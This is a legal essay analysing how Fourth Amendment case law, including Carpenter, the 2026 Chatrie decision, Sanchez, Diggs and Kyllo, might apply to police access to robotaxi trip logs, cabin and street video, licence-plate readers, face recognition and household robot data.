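A record need not meet all five. Phone companies kept CSLI for their own purposes, and customers barely knew it existed, yet the Court protected it. The tracker in *Jones* could not show where the car had been before it was installed, and it followed the car on public streets, but five justices still thought that a month of tracking violated an expectation of privacy. When a company already has the data, what probably matters most is how revealing the data is and whether the person truly shared it, because *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both used these questions to explain why the third-party doctrine did not apply.

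The Court has not said what to do when the answers conflict, as they will with autonomous vehicles. A robotaxi's trip log is precise, and the operator stores it for every rider, so police can consult it long after the journey. But the log doesn't show where the passenger goes after getting out, and the passenger deliberately gave the company the destination.

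## Trip records and cabin recordings of passengers

The robotaxi company has three records of the patient's ride to the clinic: the phone's position, the car's trip log, and video from the cabin, perhaps with sound. Any of these could show a detective that the patient went there, but a court might find that police conducted a search by obtaining one but not another. No reported ruling seems to have applied *Chatrie* to vehicle data yet, so lawyers have to argue from the five questions in the Supreme Court's location cases and a few lower-court decisions about scooters and private cars.

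| Question | Phone position | Trip log | Cabin video and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| How revealing is it? | Places the phone precisely | Gives the exact start, route and end | Shows faces, companions and behaviour, and sometimes captures speech |
| Can police look back in time? | Yes, if the operator stored it | Yes, often for the life of the account | Yes, until the operator erases it |
| Does it reach private places? | Yes, if the rider uses the app indoors | No, it stops at the kerb | Only the cabin itself |
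| Did the rider truly share it? | The app collects it during ordinary use | The rider chose the destination | The rider got into a car with cameras |
| Is it the rider's own? | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably not |

### The phone's position

The patient's strongest privacy claim concerns the phone's location, because *Chatrie* was about phone location. The U.S. Supreme Court named ride-sharing apps among those that track their users, often even when the apps are not in use. If the patient uses the app in the waiting room to book a car home, with location services on, the company may learn which building the patient is in, which the car could not have recorded from the street.

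The government's possible replies are not very strong after *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. It could argue that the justices mentioned ride-sharing apps only as background, that a robotaxi company has to know where its customer is standing, and that a rider can refuse to share their location and type in an address instead. But *Carpenter* protected cell-site records even though a phone company has to know which cell site a phone is using, and in *Chatrie* Justice Kagan gave little weight to a user's chance to decline a feature. According to a footnote in *Chatrie*, police have already sent geofence warrants to Uber and Lyft, although Google was the only company known to have responded to such warrants.

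### The trip log and the scooter case

The trip log is a much closer question. The patient chose the clinic as the destination and told the company, which could not have driven there otherwise. Kagan wrote that phone users do not truly share their location because they do not want a third party "to see or use it". The patient wanted the company to use the clinic's address, much as Miller wanted his bank to use his deposit slips. *Carpenter* also supports the government's position, because the Court remarked that people regularly leave their vehicles but carry their phones all the time.

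Venable's *Navigating Chatrie* (2026), a law firm's note for the car industry, distinguishes robotaxis from private cars. One driver or household may use a private car for years, so its data resembles a phone's. A robotaxi's operator collects and controls the data, which makes the third-party doctrine easier to apply.

The closest precedent is a lawsuit over electric scooters. Under a programme adopted in 2018, Los Angeles gave permits only to scooter companies that sent it the start point, end point and times of every ride in real time, and the route within 24 hours. The data did not include riders' names. Justin Sanchez, who used scooters to get to work and visit friends, sued the city. He alleged that the data located each scooter to within 1.11 centimetres, and that the city could easily identify riders by combining it with other information.

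In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California and Arizona, held that the city had not conducted a search. Sanchez had chosen to disclose his location each time he rented a scooter, and he conceded that a company must track a ride to charge for it. He had also agreed to privacy policies, including Lyft's, which said the company would share location data with government authorities to comply with local law.

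Hurwitz compared this to telling a taxi driver the route. He cited a 2014 decision in which a federal court in Washington found that neither taxi drivers nor their passengers could expect privacy in the pick-up and drop-off data from a GPS-equipped meter. He also cited Orin Kerr, a law professor and Fourth Amendment specialist, who suggested that such basic records are not new. That is fair as applied to a taxi firm's dispatch book, but no dispatcher could have searched every ride in a city by address.

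The panel also thought the scooter data revealed less than phone data. A rider might take one scooter to work on Friday and a different one to meet friends on Saturday, so no single scooter's record tracked a rider's movements over time. Hurwitz considered each ride similar to the single car journey in *Knotts*. He added that people can live without scooters, whereas the Court in *Carpenter* had described phones as indispensable.

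*Chatrie* has weakened much of this reasoning. The shortness of a single ride no longer helps the government much. The argument that people could do without scooters doesn't help much either, because they rent them through a phone app. The anonymity of the data also counts for less. At the first step in *Chatrie*, Google gave police data without names, yet the Court told the lower court to consider whether the warrant was valid at that step too.

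The concession that a company must track a ride to charge for it has held up better. A robotaxi needs an address to take someone there, whereas a phone can work without Google logging its position every two minutes. *Sanchez* may therefore still hold on its own facts, in which a city collected ride data without names to manage its streets. The trial judge also found that the collection, if it was a search, would be a reasonable administrative one, but the appeals court did not need to decide whether it was reasonable.

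ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022) pointed out soon after the decision that courts might still require a warrant when a detective asks for one named customer's rides.

### A month of driving in a dealer's records

A federal trial judge in Illinois had already considered a request for one person's movements. In March 2017, robbers struck a jewellery shop in Hinsdale, outside Chicago. Detectives identified the getaway car as a Lexus belonging to Tobias Diggs's wife. She had bought it on credit from a dealer, Headers Car Care, under a contract that let Headers locate the car with any tracking device in it. A Headers employee gave a detective her login to the tracking company's website, and he downloaded more than a month of GPS data without a warrant.

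The tracker had logged the car's position whenever someone started or parked it, and about every five minutes during a drive. The data showed the Lexus travelling from Diggs's address to the two other suspects' addresses and then to Hinsdale, where it was in the alley behind the shop during the robbery.

In *United States v. Diggs* (2019), Judge Feinerman held that the detective had conducted a search by obtaining the car's GPS data, and he excluded the data. The record resembled the 28 days of tracking in *Jones*, except that police had not needed to pick a suspect beforehand. The government argued that the third-party doctrine applied because the car's owner had agreed to the tracking. Feinerman answered that the Supreme Court in *Carpenter* had refused to extend the doctrine to a detailed record of someone's movements, and that GPS was more precise than the cell-site data in that case.

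The government also argued that Diggs had abandoned the car by leaving it in someone else's garage. Feinerman thought the government was confusing the car with its data. By the government's reasoning, anyone who traded in an old phone would lose all privacy in the location records it had generated.

*Diggs* looks stronger after *Chatrie*, because a court today would have less need to rely on the length of the record, as Judge Feinerman could. But *Chatrie* concerned phones and *Knotts* still stands, so a judge could hold that police may obtain a short record of a car's movements on public roads without a warrant, at least if the record ends when the driver gets out.

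Each robotaxi ride resembles a scooter rental, because the customer uses a company's vehicle once and leaves it for someone else. But the customer's account links the rides, so a request for everything on a regular rider's account could reveal months of journeys to work, to friends and to the clinic. That is much more like the record in *Diggs*, even though the rider may never have used the same car twice.

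A court that protected this history would find it hard to explain why police could obtain the record of a single trip without conducting a search. *Chatrie* leaves little room to argue that one trip is too small to count. The court could instead hold that *Miller* covers trip logs of any length, but then a prosecutor could reconstruct a year of someone's travel with a subpoena.

Treating the trip log like the phone's position fits *Chatrie* better. The car and the phone are in the same place during the ride, and ordering a car is something people ordinarily do on a phone. But so is paying a bill, so the same reasoning could extend to payment records. Justice Alito asked in his dissent how the majority would classify location data from Apple Pay, and the majority did not answer. Until a higher court resolves the question, judges in the Ninth Circuit may well follow *Sanchez*, while judges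 elsewhere can follow *Diggs* instead.

### Whose privacy is at stake in a car

A person can object only to a search that affected their own rights. For cars, the main cases are *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978) and *Byrd v. United States* (2018). In *Rakas*, police stopped a suspected getaway car after a clothing shop robbery and found a sawn-off rifle under the front passenger seat and shells in the locked glove compartment. The Supreme Court held that two passengers could not challenge the search, because they did not own the car or claim the rifle or the shells. Being a passenger did not by itself give them a legitimate expectation of privacy in those parts of the car.

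Terrence Byrd was driving alone in a car that a friend had rented, and the rental agreement did not list him as a driver. Pennsylvania state troopers stopped him and found body armour and 49 bricks of heroin in the boot. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that someone in lawful possession and control of a rental car can expect privacy in it, even if the agreement does not authorise them to drive. An important reason was that such a driver can keep other people out. A car thief cannot expect privacy in the stolen car. The Court left the lower courts to consider whether Byrd had used his friend to obtain a car he could not have rented himself.

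A robotaxi passenger resembles Byrd in some ways and the passengers in *Rakas* in others. The passenger has the cabin to themselves during the ride and can expect that no stranger will get in. But they cannot drive the car, and the company can send it elsewhere as soon as the ride ends. If police searched under the seats, the robotaxi passenger would probably have a stronger argument than the *Rakas* passengers but a weaker one than Byrd.

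These cases matter less when police want data, because the person's interest is in the record rather than the car. In *Diggs*, the government suggested in a footnote that Diggs might have no standing to object because his wife owned the Lexus. Feinerman replied that Diggs did not need a property interest in the car because the data described his own movements. The same reasoning would help the patient. It might also help a companion who shared the ride, although the trip log would be in the patient's name and might not show that anyone else was there.

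### Video and sound from the cabin

In *Katz*, the Supreme Court said that a person in a phone booth could rely on the Fourth Amendment, just as a person in a taxicab could. But a taxi driver can see the passengers, usually hears them and may later tell police what they said or did. Passengers take that risk, as they would with anyone else in earshot.

Removing the driver makes the cabin more private in one respect, because two passengers may reasonably think that nobody is listening while the microphones are off. If police arranged for the company to turn them on secretly during the patient's next ride, the case would be very close to *Katz*. A call to support is less private, because the employee on the line could repeat what the patient said. That reasoning applies less clearly to a companion's remarks that the microphone happened to pick up.

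The passenger has a weaker case with stored video. The company films the cabin for its own purposes, such as safety, and the passenger has probably agreed to a notice about it. The government would compare the video to a bank's security tape. It could also cite *Smith* to argue that the camera replaces the driver who used to watch passengers in the mirror.

Comparing a cabin camera to a human driver understates what the camera does. A driver with twenty fares a day forgets most of them and cannot replay a ride from last month for police. The video may also show a referral letter on the patient's lap, or the patient crying on the way home, neither of which the company needed to know to provide the ride. Kagan's account of sharing depended on what the user wanted. The passenger had to let the company film the ride to get a lift, but did not want anyone to watch the video.

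Even so, a lower court would have to go well beyond *Chatrie* to accept this argument, because the video is not phone location data and passengers do not usually consult or edit it as people do their own photographs. Justice Gorsuch's property approach would probably not help passengers either if the terms of service give the recording to the operator.

Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* quotes Kerr as saying that people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home. A similar oddity could arise in a robotaxi, where police might need a warrant for the location of a passenger's phone but not for video of the passenger holding it.

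### Self-driving cars that people own

If the patient owned the self-driving car, police could seek its data from the manufacturer or from the car itself. If they took it from the car, the owner could argue that they had trespassed, an argument a robotaxi passenger lacks. The Supreme Court of Georgia accepted a trespass argument in a case about crash data. Victor Mobley's Dodge Charger had collided with another car, killing both of that car's occupants. Midpage's *Mobley v. State* recounts that an investigator without a warrant got into the Charger at the scene, plugged a device into its airbag control module and downloaded data showing a speed of about 100 miles per hour. A colleague obtained a warrant the next day to seize the modules, but investigators downloaded no further data.

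Justice Blackwell explained in *Mobley v. The State* (2019) that the trial court admitted the data because it found that police would inevitably have discovered it lawfully. The state supreme court disagreed. According to Proskauer's *Warrantless Retrieval of Electronic Automobile Data Held to Be Unreasonable Search* (2019), it held that retrieving the data was a search whether or not Mobley had a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The prosecution had identified no applicable exception to the warrant requirement, so the trial court should have excluded the evidence.

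*Chatrie* does not change the result in *Mobley*, because the Georgia court relied on the physical intrusion into the car. *Mobley* would not help an owner if police got the data from the manufacturer after the car had sent it there, because they would not have touched the car. The owner would have to argue from *Diggs* and *Chatrie* instead.

Under the automobile exception, police may also search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause to believe it contains evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court created the rule in *Carroll v. United States* (1925), after federal agents searched a car for bootleg liquor, because a driver could leave before an officer found a judge. In *California v. Carney* (1985), the Court also reasoned that people expect less privacy in vehicles, which are heavily regulated, than in their homes. Officers may open a container in the car if they have probable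 cause to believe it holds the evidence, even after they have taken the car to a police station.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a car's computer counts as one of those containers. The government can argue that the exception has never depended on the kind of evidence a car holds, so if officers may take apart a seat to look for whiskey, they may also read a memory chip that probably recorded a fatal crash. Data can also disappear, since a car may overwrite old video or its owner may delete it remotely.

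*Riley v. California* (2014) provides the best argument for requiring a warrant to read a self-driving car's data. Police may usually search the belongings of someone they arrest, but the Supreme Court unanimously refused to extend that rule to phones, because a phone holds so much more information than a wallet or a cigarette packet. A self-driving car could hold months of routes and cabin video, which would reveal far more than the objects police usually find in a car. The analogy is imperfect because the exception for searches during an arrest has different justifications from the exception for vehicle searches. A sensible compromise would let officers secure the car or copy its memory at once but require a warrant before they read the data.

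Even if courts apply the automobile exception to a car's computer, it should not extend to data stored elsewhere. Probable cause to search a vehicle does not let police search a server in another state. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court reasoned similarly about data in the cloud, comparing a phone that can reach it to a key in a suspect's pocket, which does not entitle police to unlock and search a house. The Court also held in *Collins v. Virginia* (2018) that the exception does not allow officers to enter the area immediately around a home to reach a vehicle. A self-driving car parked beside its owner's house may therefore be safer from a warrantless search than the same car on the street.

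### A burglar's ride in San Francisco

A burglar left a San Francisco yoga studio in a Waymo robotaxi. Fox News' *Thief uses Waymo as a getaway car* reported that police believed it might be the city's first known getaway in a self-driving car. Police obtained a warrant for the car's video and the account that had ordered the ride, according to Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi*, which quotes the *San Francisco Chronicle*. The account information did not lead them to the suspect. Sergeant Tim Faye said that criminals often order services with stolen information or a burner phone, but he did not say that this burglar had.

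If the burglar did use a stolen account, he probably had little constitutional protection. Under *Byrd*, a car thief has no expectation of privacy in the stolen car, and a court could apply the same reasoning to a ride on a stolen account. The account's real owner would be in a different position, because a request for the account's full history would also expose the owner's trips.

Delay hindered the investigators more than the Fourth Amendment did. Waymo had erased the cabin video by the time they sought the warrant in April 2026, according to Popular Science's *Police can't find shoplifter who fled in self-driving Waymo*. After a grocery shop robbery in January 2025, by contrast, police immediately tracked down the thief's Waymo, according to Jalopnik's *Burglary Suspect Makes A Clean Getaway In A Waymo*.

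Waymo still had exterior video from the San Francisco car, but the faces were blurred. Jalopnik says Waymo blurs faces for privacy reasons, while Popular Science attributes the blurring to data privacy laws. If the blurring was Waymo's choice and it had kept the originals, investigators could have sought them with a warrant.

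## Street video from robotaxis, delivery robots and parked cars

The robotaxi that takes the patient to the clinic also films the people it passes. Suppose it films a woman walking into the clinic as it pulls up. She has no account with the company and has not agreed to anything. If police obtain only that clip, it is hard to say that they have searched her. They may have searched her if they obtain a month of clips of her from hundreds of cars, and trial judges have disagreed about similar collections since *Chatrie*.

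### One clip

*Katz* does not protect what people knowingly expose to the public, and anyone on the pavement could have watched the woman go in. The U.S. Supreme Court has applied the same idea to let officers use aircraft to look for evidence without a warrant, as Justice Alito pointed out in his *Chatrie* dissent.

A judge would probably hold that obtaining the clip was not a search of the woman, even if it reveals something she would much rather keep to herself. She could argue that Justice Kagan considered such a visit private in *Chatrie*, but Kagan was writing about phones, which go indoors with their owners. The car's cameras can no longer film her once the door closes.

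That reasoning is weaker for a collection of clips, because five justices in *Jones* objected to a month of tracking on public streets. The bystander's case therefore depends on how much of her life the combined clips would cover.

### What police have asked for

In April 2019, the driver of a black Jeep Patriot hit a cyclist in Chandler, Arizona, and drove off. Police found footage of a damaged Jeep from a nearby house but could not read its plate. They got a warrant for video from any Waymo minivan that had been in an area of about one square mile between 6 and 6.30 p.m., according to Phoenix New Times' *Chandler Hit-and-Run Highlights Tech Companies’ Cozy Relationship With Police* (2020). Two weeks later, Waymo sent a clip of a matching Jeep passing one of its cars, but that plate was unreadable too. Detectives then sent Google a geofence warrant and had received no answer by November,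 when they suspended the investigation.

San Francisco police told officers in a training document that self-driving cars could be useful sources of video for investigations, according to *San Francisco police obtain autonomous vehicle video footage*, a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Vice obtained the document in 2022. In 2023, Bloomberg found nine search warrants for Waymo footage in San Francisco and Maricopa County, which includes Chandler, and one for footage from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since left the robotaxi business. The cases included burglaries, aggravated assaults and an attempted kidnapping, according to The Star's *Eyes everywhere*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

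That count is a poor guide to how often police request video today, because it is more than three years old, covers only two places and leaves out any warrants under seal. Waymo gave Bloomberg no number and said only that it received requests occasionally.

The footage has been of mixed value. After the 2021 murder of Uber driver Ahmed Yusufi in San Francisco, police demanded hours of video from Waymo cars that had been nearby, but none had filmed the suspect's car. In Mesa, Arizona, a teenager said that a man had tried to force her into his vehicle while she was trying to get into a Waymo. A detective obtained the Waymo's video, saw no evidence of a crime and closed the case, so the footage probably spared the man further investigation.

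In April 2025, Los Angeles police posted video from a Waymo driverless car on YouTube that showed a human-driven car hitting a pedestrian, and asked the public to identify the driver, 404 Media reported in *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. When police publish a clip like this, they also publish footage of any bystanders in it.

Waymo told Bloomberg that it blurs faces and licence plates in the video it gives police, to protect bystanders. Two of the burglary warrants mentioned this practice and called for "a true and accurate depiction" of the recordings, apparently to obtain unblurred video.

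Parked cars also film the street. A Tesla in Sentry Mode records its surroundings while it is locked and empty. The owner can keep the video on a USB drive in the car, so police who want it may take the whole car. Oakland police got warrants to tow Teslas at least three times in 2024, according to Daily Journal's *Legal battles in the electric vehicle era* (2024). One was a Model X parked outside a beauty supply shop during a gunfight, and its video helped prosecutors charge two people with murder. In another case, officers investigating a killing at a hotel could not reach the Tesla's owner, a Canadian tourist. He returned as they were hooking up his car to tow it and gave them the drive.

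Towing a car is a seizure, so the owner has a Fourth Amendment claim that the people in the video lack. The owner's privacy claim is weaker. Laurie Levenson, a law professor at Loyola, told the Daily Journal that owners probably cannot claim privacy if their cameras filmed only events in public, though the same drive might hold private scenes from the owner's garage. Losing the car can matter more to the owner than the loss of privacy. Robin Perry, a Long Beach lawyer, recalled a homicide case in which an innocent owner went without a car for months because it was evidence. Perry suggested that police take only the drive where possible, which would usually serve them just as well.

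Delivery robots have produced less reported evidence, apart from the video that Serve Robotics gave police after the attempted theft in Hollywood. But a robot on the pavement films people at closer range than a car does. It also moves at roughly walking pace, so it could keep a pedestrian going the same way in view for several minutes.

### How often a fleet passes

A large robotaxi fleet could come fairly close to continuous surveillance of a city's streets, by a rough calculation. If 1,000 robotaxis average 15 miles an hour, including stops, in a city with 1,200 miles of street, they drive 15,000 miles an hour in total. They therefore pass each point 12.5 times an hour on average, or about 2.1 times in ten minutes. If the passes are random and independent, the chance of at least one in those ten minutes is 1 − e<sup>−2.08</sup>, or about 88%.

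| Assumption | Passes per hour | Chance of a pass in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cars are moving | 12.5 | 88% |
| Half are parked or charging | 6.25 | 65% |
| All are moving, but over four times as much street | 3.1 | 41% |
| All are moving, but this street gets a tenth of the average traffic | 1.25 | 19% |

The first two rows assume that cars are spread evenly over the streets. Real robotaxis concentrate on main roads and around stations and restaurants, so a clinic on a busy avenue would get far more passes than a cul-de-sac. Waymo reportedly had about 1,000 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area in late 2025, but they served towns well to the south as well as the city, so the third row was probably more accurate there than the first.

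Each passing car also films a person only briefly. If its cameras can show her clearly within 200 feet in either direction, a car moving at 15 miles an hour has her in view for about 18 seconds. Even with all 1,000 cars moving, a given doorway would have a car close enough to film it only about 6% of the time. The fleet would very likely record part of a ten-minute street fight, but it would probably miss the few seconds in which the woman enters the clinic.

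The cars would be much less likely to miss her on the way there. On a 20-minute walk she would pass about four of them, and the chance of passing none would be under 2%. All this assumes that the operator keeps the video, that nothing blocks the view and that police know where to look.

### Pole cameras and the Baltimore planes

In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), investigators who suspected Tuggle of dealing methamphetamine mounted three cameras on utility poles near his Illinois home and filmed the outside of the house continuously for about 18 months without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that this was not a search, because passers-by could see the same things and the cameras did not follow Tuggle when he left. The judges were uneasy about where their reasoning might lead as cameras become more common.

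In *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), the First Circuit split three to three on whether police had conducted a search by recording a house in Massachusetts with a pole camera for eight months, although all six judges agreed that prosecutors could use the video. Another federal appeals court rejected a challenge to pole-camera footage but warned, in a passage the Congressional Research Service quotes, that the answer might change if police watched for longer or combined the camera with face recognition, automated tracking or AI.

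These cases help the government when it asks a robotaxi company for video of one corner, even several weeks of it, because the cars would have recorded that corner far less completely than a pole camera does. The cases help less when police want to follow a person from street to street, which the cameras in *Tuggle* could not do.

The nearest precedent is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Baltimore police had hired a company to fly planes over the city for up to 12 hours a day and photograph about 90% of it roughly once a second. People appeared only as dots, but analysts could follow a dot away from a crime scene, or back in time to where it had come from, and then use street cameras and license plate readers to identify the person. The company kept the pictures for 45 days.

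The full Fourth Circuit held that police conducted a search when they accessed this data. The planes did not fly at night, so analysts could not follow one dot from day to day. The majority thought these gaps gave people little protection, because most people start and end the day at home, and police could combine the tracks with other information to identify them.

*Beautiful Struggle* is the bystander's best case. The people in the pictures had no account with the company that took them and were outdoors, where their neighbours could see them. But the Baltimore planes could follow someone without a break for hours, whereas the fleet in the calculation would film the woman about four times on a 20-minute walk. Her lawyer would have to persuade a court that police could infer her movements between those sightings as easily as the Baltimore analysts could fill the gaps in their footage.

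### Licence-plate readers before *Chatrie*

Automated licence-plate readers record more like a robotaxi fleet does. They photograph each passing vehicle and store the plate with the time and place, producing scattered sightings that police can search later. Flock Safety, one of several companies in the business, operates about 120,000 of the cameras in the United States, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. The cameras are fixed while a robotaxi moves, but in both cases a court has to assess how complete a picture the sightings give.

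Before *Chatrie*, federal courts generally sided with the police, though sometimes with reservations. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a case about ten robberies, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio said a warrantless database search raised a "close and difficult constitutional question" but admitted the evidence.

The fullest test came from Norfolk, Virginia, where two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city over its Flock cameras. *Angry Norfolk residents lose lawsuit to stop Flock license plate scanners* (Farivar, 2026) reports that the cameras had captured their cars hundreds of times. Norfolk had 176 cameras in 75 clusters, and police could search the pictures for 21 days. In 2025 a federal judge let the suit go forward. According to the Institute for Justice (2025), the public-interest law firm that represents the drivers, the judge wrote that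 a reasonable person could think the system violated society's expectations of privacy.

In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city without a trial in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). The federal government had filed a statement supporting the city. According to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), which urges the appeals court to reverse, the judge found that the city's Flock cameras did not capture the whole of anyone's movements. A state judge in Norfolk had required a warrant for the same Flock data in 2024, but the Court of Appeals of Virginia (2025) overturned that decision.

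The *Schmidt* ruling came five months before *Chatrie*, and the drivers' appeal is pending in the Fourth Circuit, which decided *Beautiful Struggle*. A city could argue that 75 fixed sites leave most streets unwatched, but an operator with a thousand moving cars could not, because its cars would eventually pass almost every address in the service area.

### Three rulings since *Chatrie*

In *United States v. Riley*, the first ruling after *Chatrie*, a federal judge in California held that police did not conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they used two California cities' Flock cameras to investigate two kidnappings (Kerr, *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"*, Reason, 2026). They obtained four photographs of a suspect's car from each city. The photographs did not let police reconstruct the suspect's full route or learn about his private life.

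The second ruling reached the opposite result. In May 2026, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, saw Melisa Kyle change lanes without signalling. Her car had a California plate, so he looked it up in Flock's national database, then stopped her and searched the database further. It showed more than fifty sightings of the car in several states over a month. He questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Judge Sara Hill excluded the drugs on 1 October (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence decision*). She relied heavily on *Chatrie* and described the use of the cameras as "persistent, dragnet-style surveillance".

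Matthew Tokson, a law professor, argued on 10 November in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that recent cases point towards a warrant requirement. About two weeks later, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to follow Hill. He reasoned that a Flock camera captures a car only at one moment on a public road, and that drivers appear in the data only if they pass a camera. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he would not speculate about what Flock's system might become.

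The size of the database distinguishes *Riley* from Hill's decision better than the number of pictures does. The police in *Riley* searched two cities' cameras, while the deputy in Oklahoma could look for Kyle's car across the country. There were eight pictures in *Riley* and about fifty sightings of Kyle's car in a month, but *Chatrie* makes it difficult to rely on that difference. Google logged about fifty location points for Chatrie in just two hours, and the Supreme Court refused to make the answer depend on quantity.

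Lewis was right that a judge should decide on the system as it is. But judging a network that can already find one car in several states takes little speculation, and Kagan's reasoning in *Chatrie* was about what a database lets police do. Hill's opinion is weak in its answer to the argument about public roads. She observed that phones "also move in public places", but phones also go indoors with their owners, where a plate reader cannot track people.

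The size of such a network matters to people visiting clinics. In May 2025, Texas officers searched 83,000 plate-reader cameras nationwide, including cameras in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his officers wanted to get her to a hospital. Whether or not that was the whole reason, the technology would also have allowed officers to search for her for a worse one.

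Higher courts may soon settle some of this. The Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Alabama, heard argument on plate readers on 29 July 2026 but had not ruled by mid-September. Until appeals courts rule, a request to a robotaxi company for every car's video of one street at 9.10 looks more like *Riley*, while a request for every clip of one person looks more like the search of Kyle's travels.

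### Face recognition and AI video search

Police can make that second request only if someone can find the person in the video. A plate reader turns each picture into a line of text, so a detective can type in a plate and get a list of matches. Ordinary street video has no such index, so to find the woman, a detective would have to know roughly where she had been and when, and then watch the recordings, which could take years for a thousand cars.

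Face recognition software would remove that obstacle. It compares a face in one picture with the faces in others, so police could start from the woman's driving licence photograph and ask for every match. If she walked 20 minutes each way to work, the fleet in the calculation would pass her about eight times a day, or roughly 170 times in a month of 20 working days, more than three times the number of sightings in the Oklahoma case. Most of the sightings would show the same few streets, and many would be too poor to match, but the rest could include one from the morning she went to the clinic instead of work.

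AI video search can pick out a person without using their face. The Congressional Research Service reports that Flock already lets police search for vehicles by description, such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". Police could use the same method to search for a woman in a green coat leaving a clinic between nine and ten. Blurring her face would prevent face recognition, but police could still find her by her clothing.

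The government can argue that indexing video by face adds no new pictures, and that a faster way to sort frames does not make them private if each shows only what the public could see. But the phone records in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* also existed before police asked for them, and the justices still objected to how easily police could search them. By that reasoning, once a video archive has a face index, obtaining the results of a query could be a Fourth Amendment search, even though obtaining a clip before the archive was indexed was not.

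One federal trial judge, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, wondered whether and when AI could make a camera network too intrusive. A defendant who argues that a network has become too intrusive will need evidence of how many cars the operator runs, how long it keeps video and what its software can find. In *Riley*, the judge ruled for the government partly because the record showed no such capability.

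An operator can decline to build an index, but this protects bystanders only if police cannot get the raw video in bulk. Officers with a week of recordings from every car in a city could run their own face recognition software on them. This would give police something close to Baltimore's aerial surveillance program, except that the recordings would show people's faces, while Baltimore's images showed people only as dots.

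## Robots inside the home

While the patient is at the clinic, the robot is cleaning the patient's home. If an officer walked in uninvited to watch it work, that would clearly be a search. But the officer may not need to go in, because the robot's operator already has a map of the home, the cleaning log and perhaps video. American law protects the inside of a home more strongly than any other place, mostly by stopping police from entering or looking in. Courts have said much less about residents who buy a machine that sends the same information to a company.

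### A heat scan and a drug dog

In 1991, a federal agent suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growers use hot lamps, so two agents scanned the building from a parked car with a thermal imager. The garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the home and much hotter than the neighbours' homes. The agents used the scan, tips and Kyllo's utility bills to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

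In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that a thermal scan of a home was a search. Police conduct a search when they use technology to learn anything about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in, at least if the technology is not in general public use. The dissenters objected that the imager had only measured heat on the outside of the walls. Justice Scalia answered for the majority that a powerful microphone also picks up only the sound that leaves a house. The majority did not care that the agents had to infer what was causing the heat, or that the scan showed nothing very personal, because in the home "all details are intimate details". By that standard, a list of someone's furniture is intimate too.

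*Florida v. Jardines* (2013) relied on property rights instead. Police near Miami had a tip about marijuana in Joelis Jardines's house, so they took a drug dog onto his porch, where it smelled the drug at the front door. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, because the porch counts as part of the home. Custom permits visitors to walk up and knock, but not to bring a trained dog to look for evidence.

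*Jardines* partly helps a robot's owner because it recognises that permission to enter can be limited to a purpose. An owner who lets a robot in to vacuum has not agreed to an investigation. But the officers in *Jardines* stood on the porch themselves, whereas an officer can send a demand to a robot company without going near the house.

### Home data on a company's server

In Kyllo v. United States, agents learned something about what was going on inside a home from utility bills as well as a thermal imager, but the Supreme Court ruled only on the imager. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant could stand without the scan, and the agents could still rely on the bills.

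The government can argue that a robot's map is like those bills. The resident chose the robot, connected it and let it send the map, which people who own iRobot's robots can prevent. Police who ask the company for a copy do not sense anything in the home. In *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled for the government in a dispute over ordinary electricity readings that police got from a utility.

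The resident can answer that *Kyllo* protects what happens inside a home, and that police learn the same things whether they use a thermal imager or a company's server. *Karo* also protected the inside of a house from a beeper hidden in a can the suspects had bought. *Chatrie* treated files on Google's servers as the user's own. A robot's map resembles those files more than a robotaxi's trip log does, because the robot's owner views the map in an app and names the rooms.

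The appeals court ruling closest to the resident's situation concerns electricity meters. Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electricity utility and replaced residents' meters with smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes. It kept the readings for up to three years. Appliances draw power in distinctive patterns, so an analyst could work out from the readings which appliances a household had and when it used them. A group of residents sued, saying the readings would show when people slept, ate and went out.

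In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that collecting smart-meter readings was a search because they revealed at least as much as the heat scan in *Kyllo*. The city argued that residents had shared the data by buying electricity. The court rejected this because the city owned the utility, so no third party was involved. It also doubted that the third-party doctrine would apply otherwise, because people do not accept near-constant monitoring just by having electricity at home.

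But the residents lost, because the court found the search reasonable. The utility collected the data to run the grid, its own staff reviewed it, and the city had promised not to give it to police without a warrant or court order. A detective who wants a robot's data for a prosecution could not rely on any of those reasons. The court also warned that it might decide differently if the readings were more frequent or easier for police to get.

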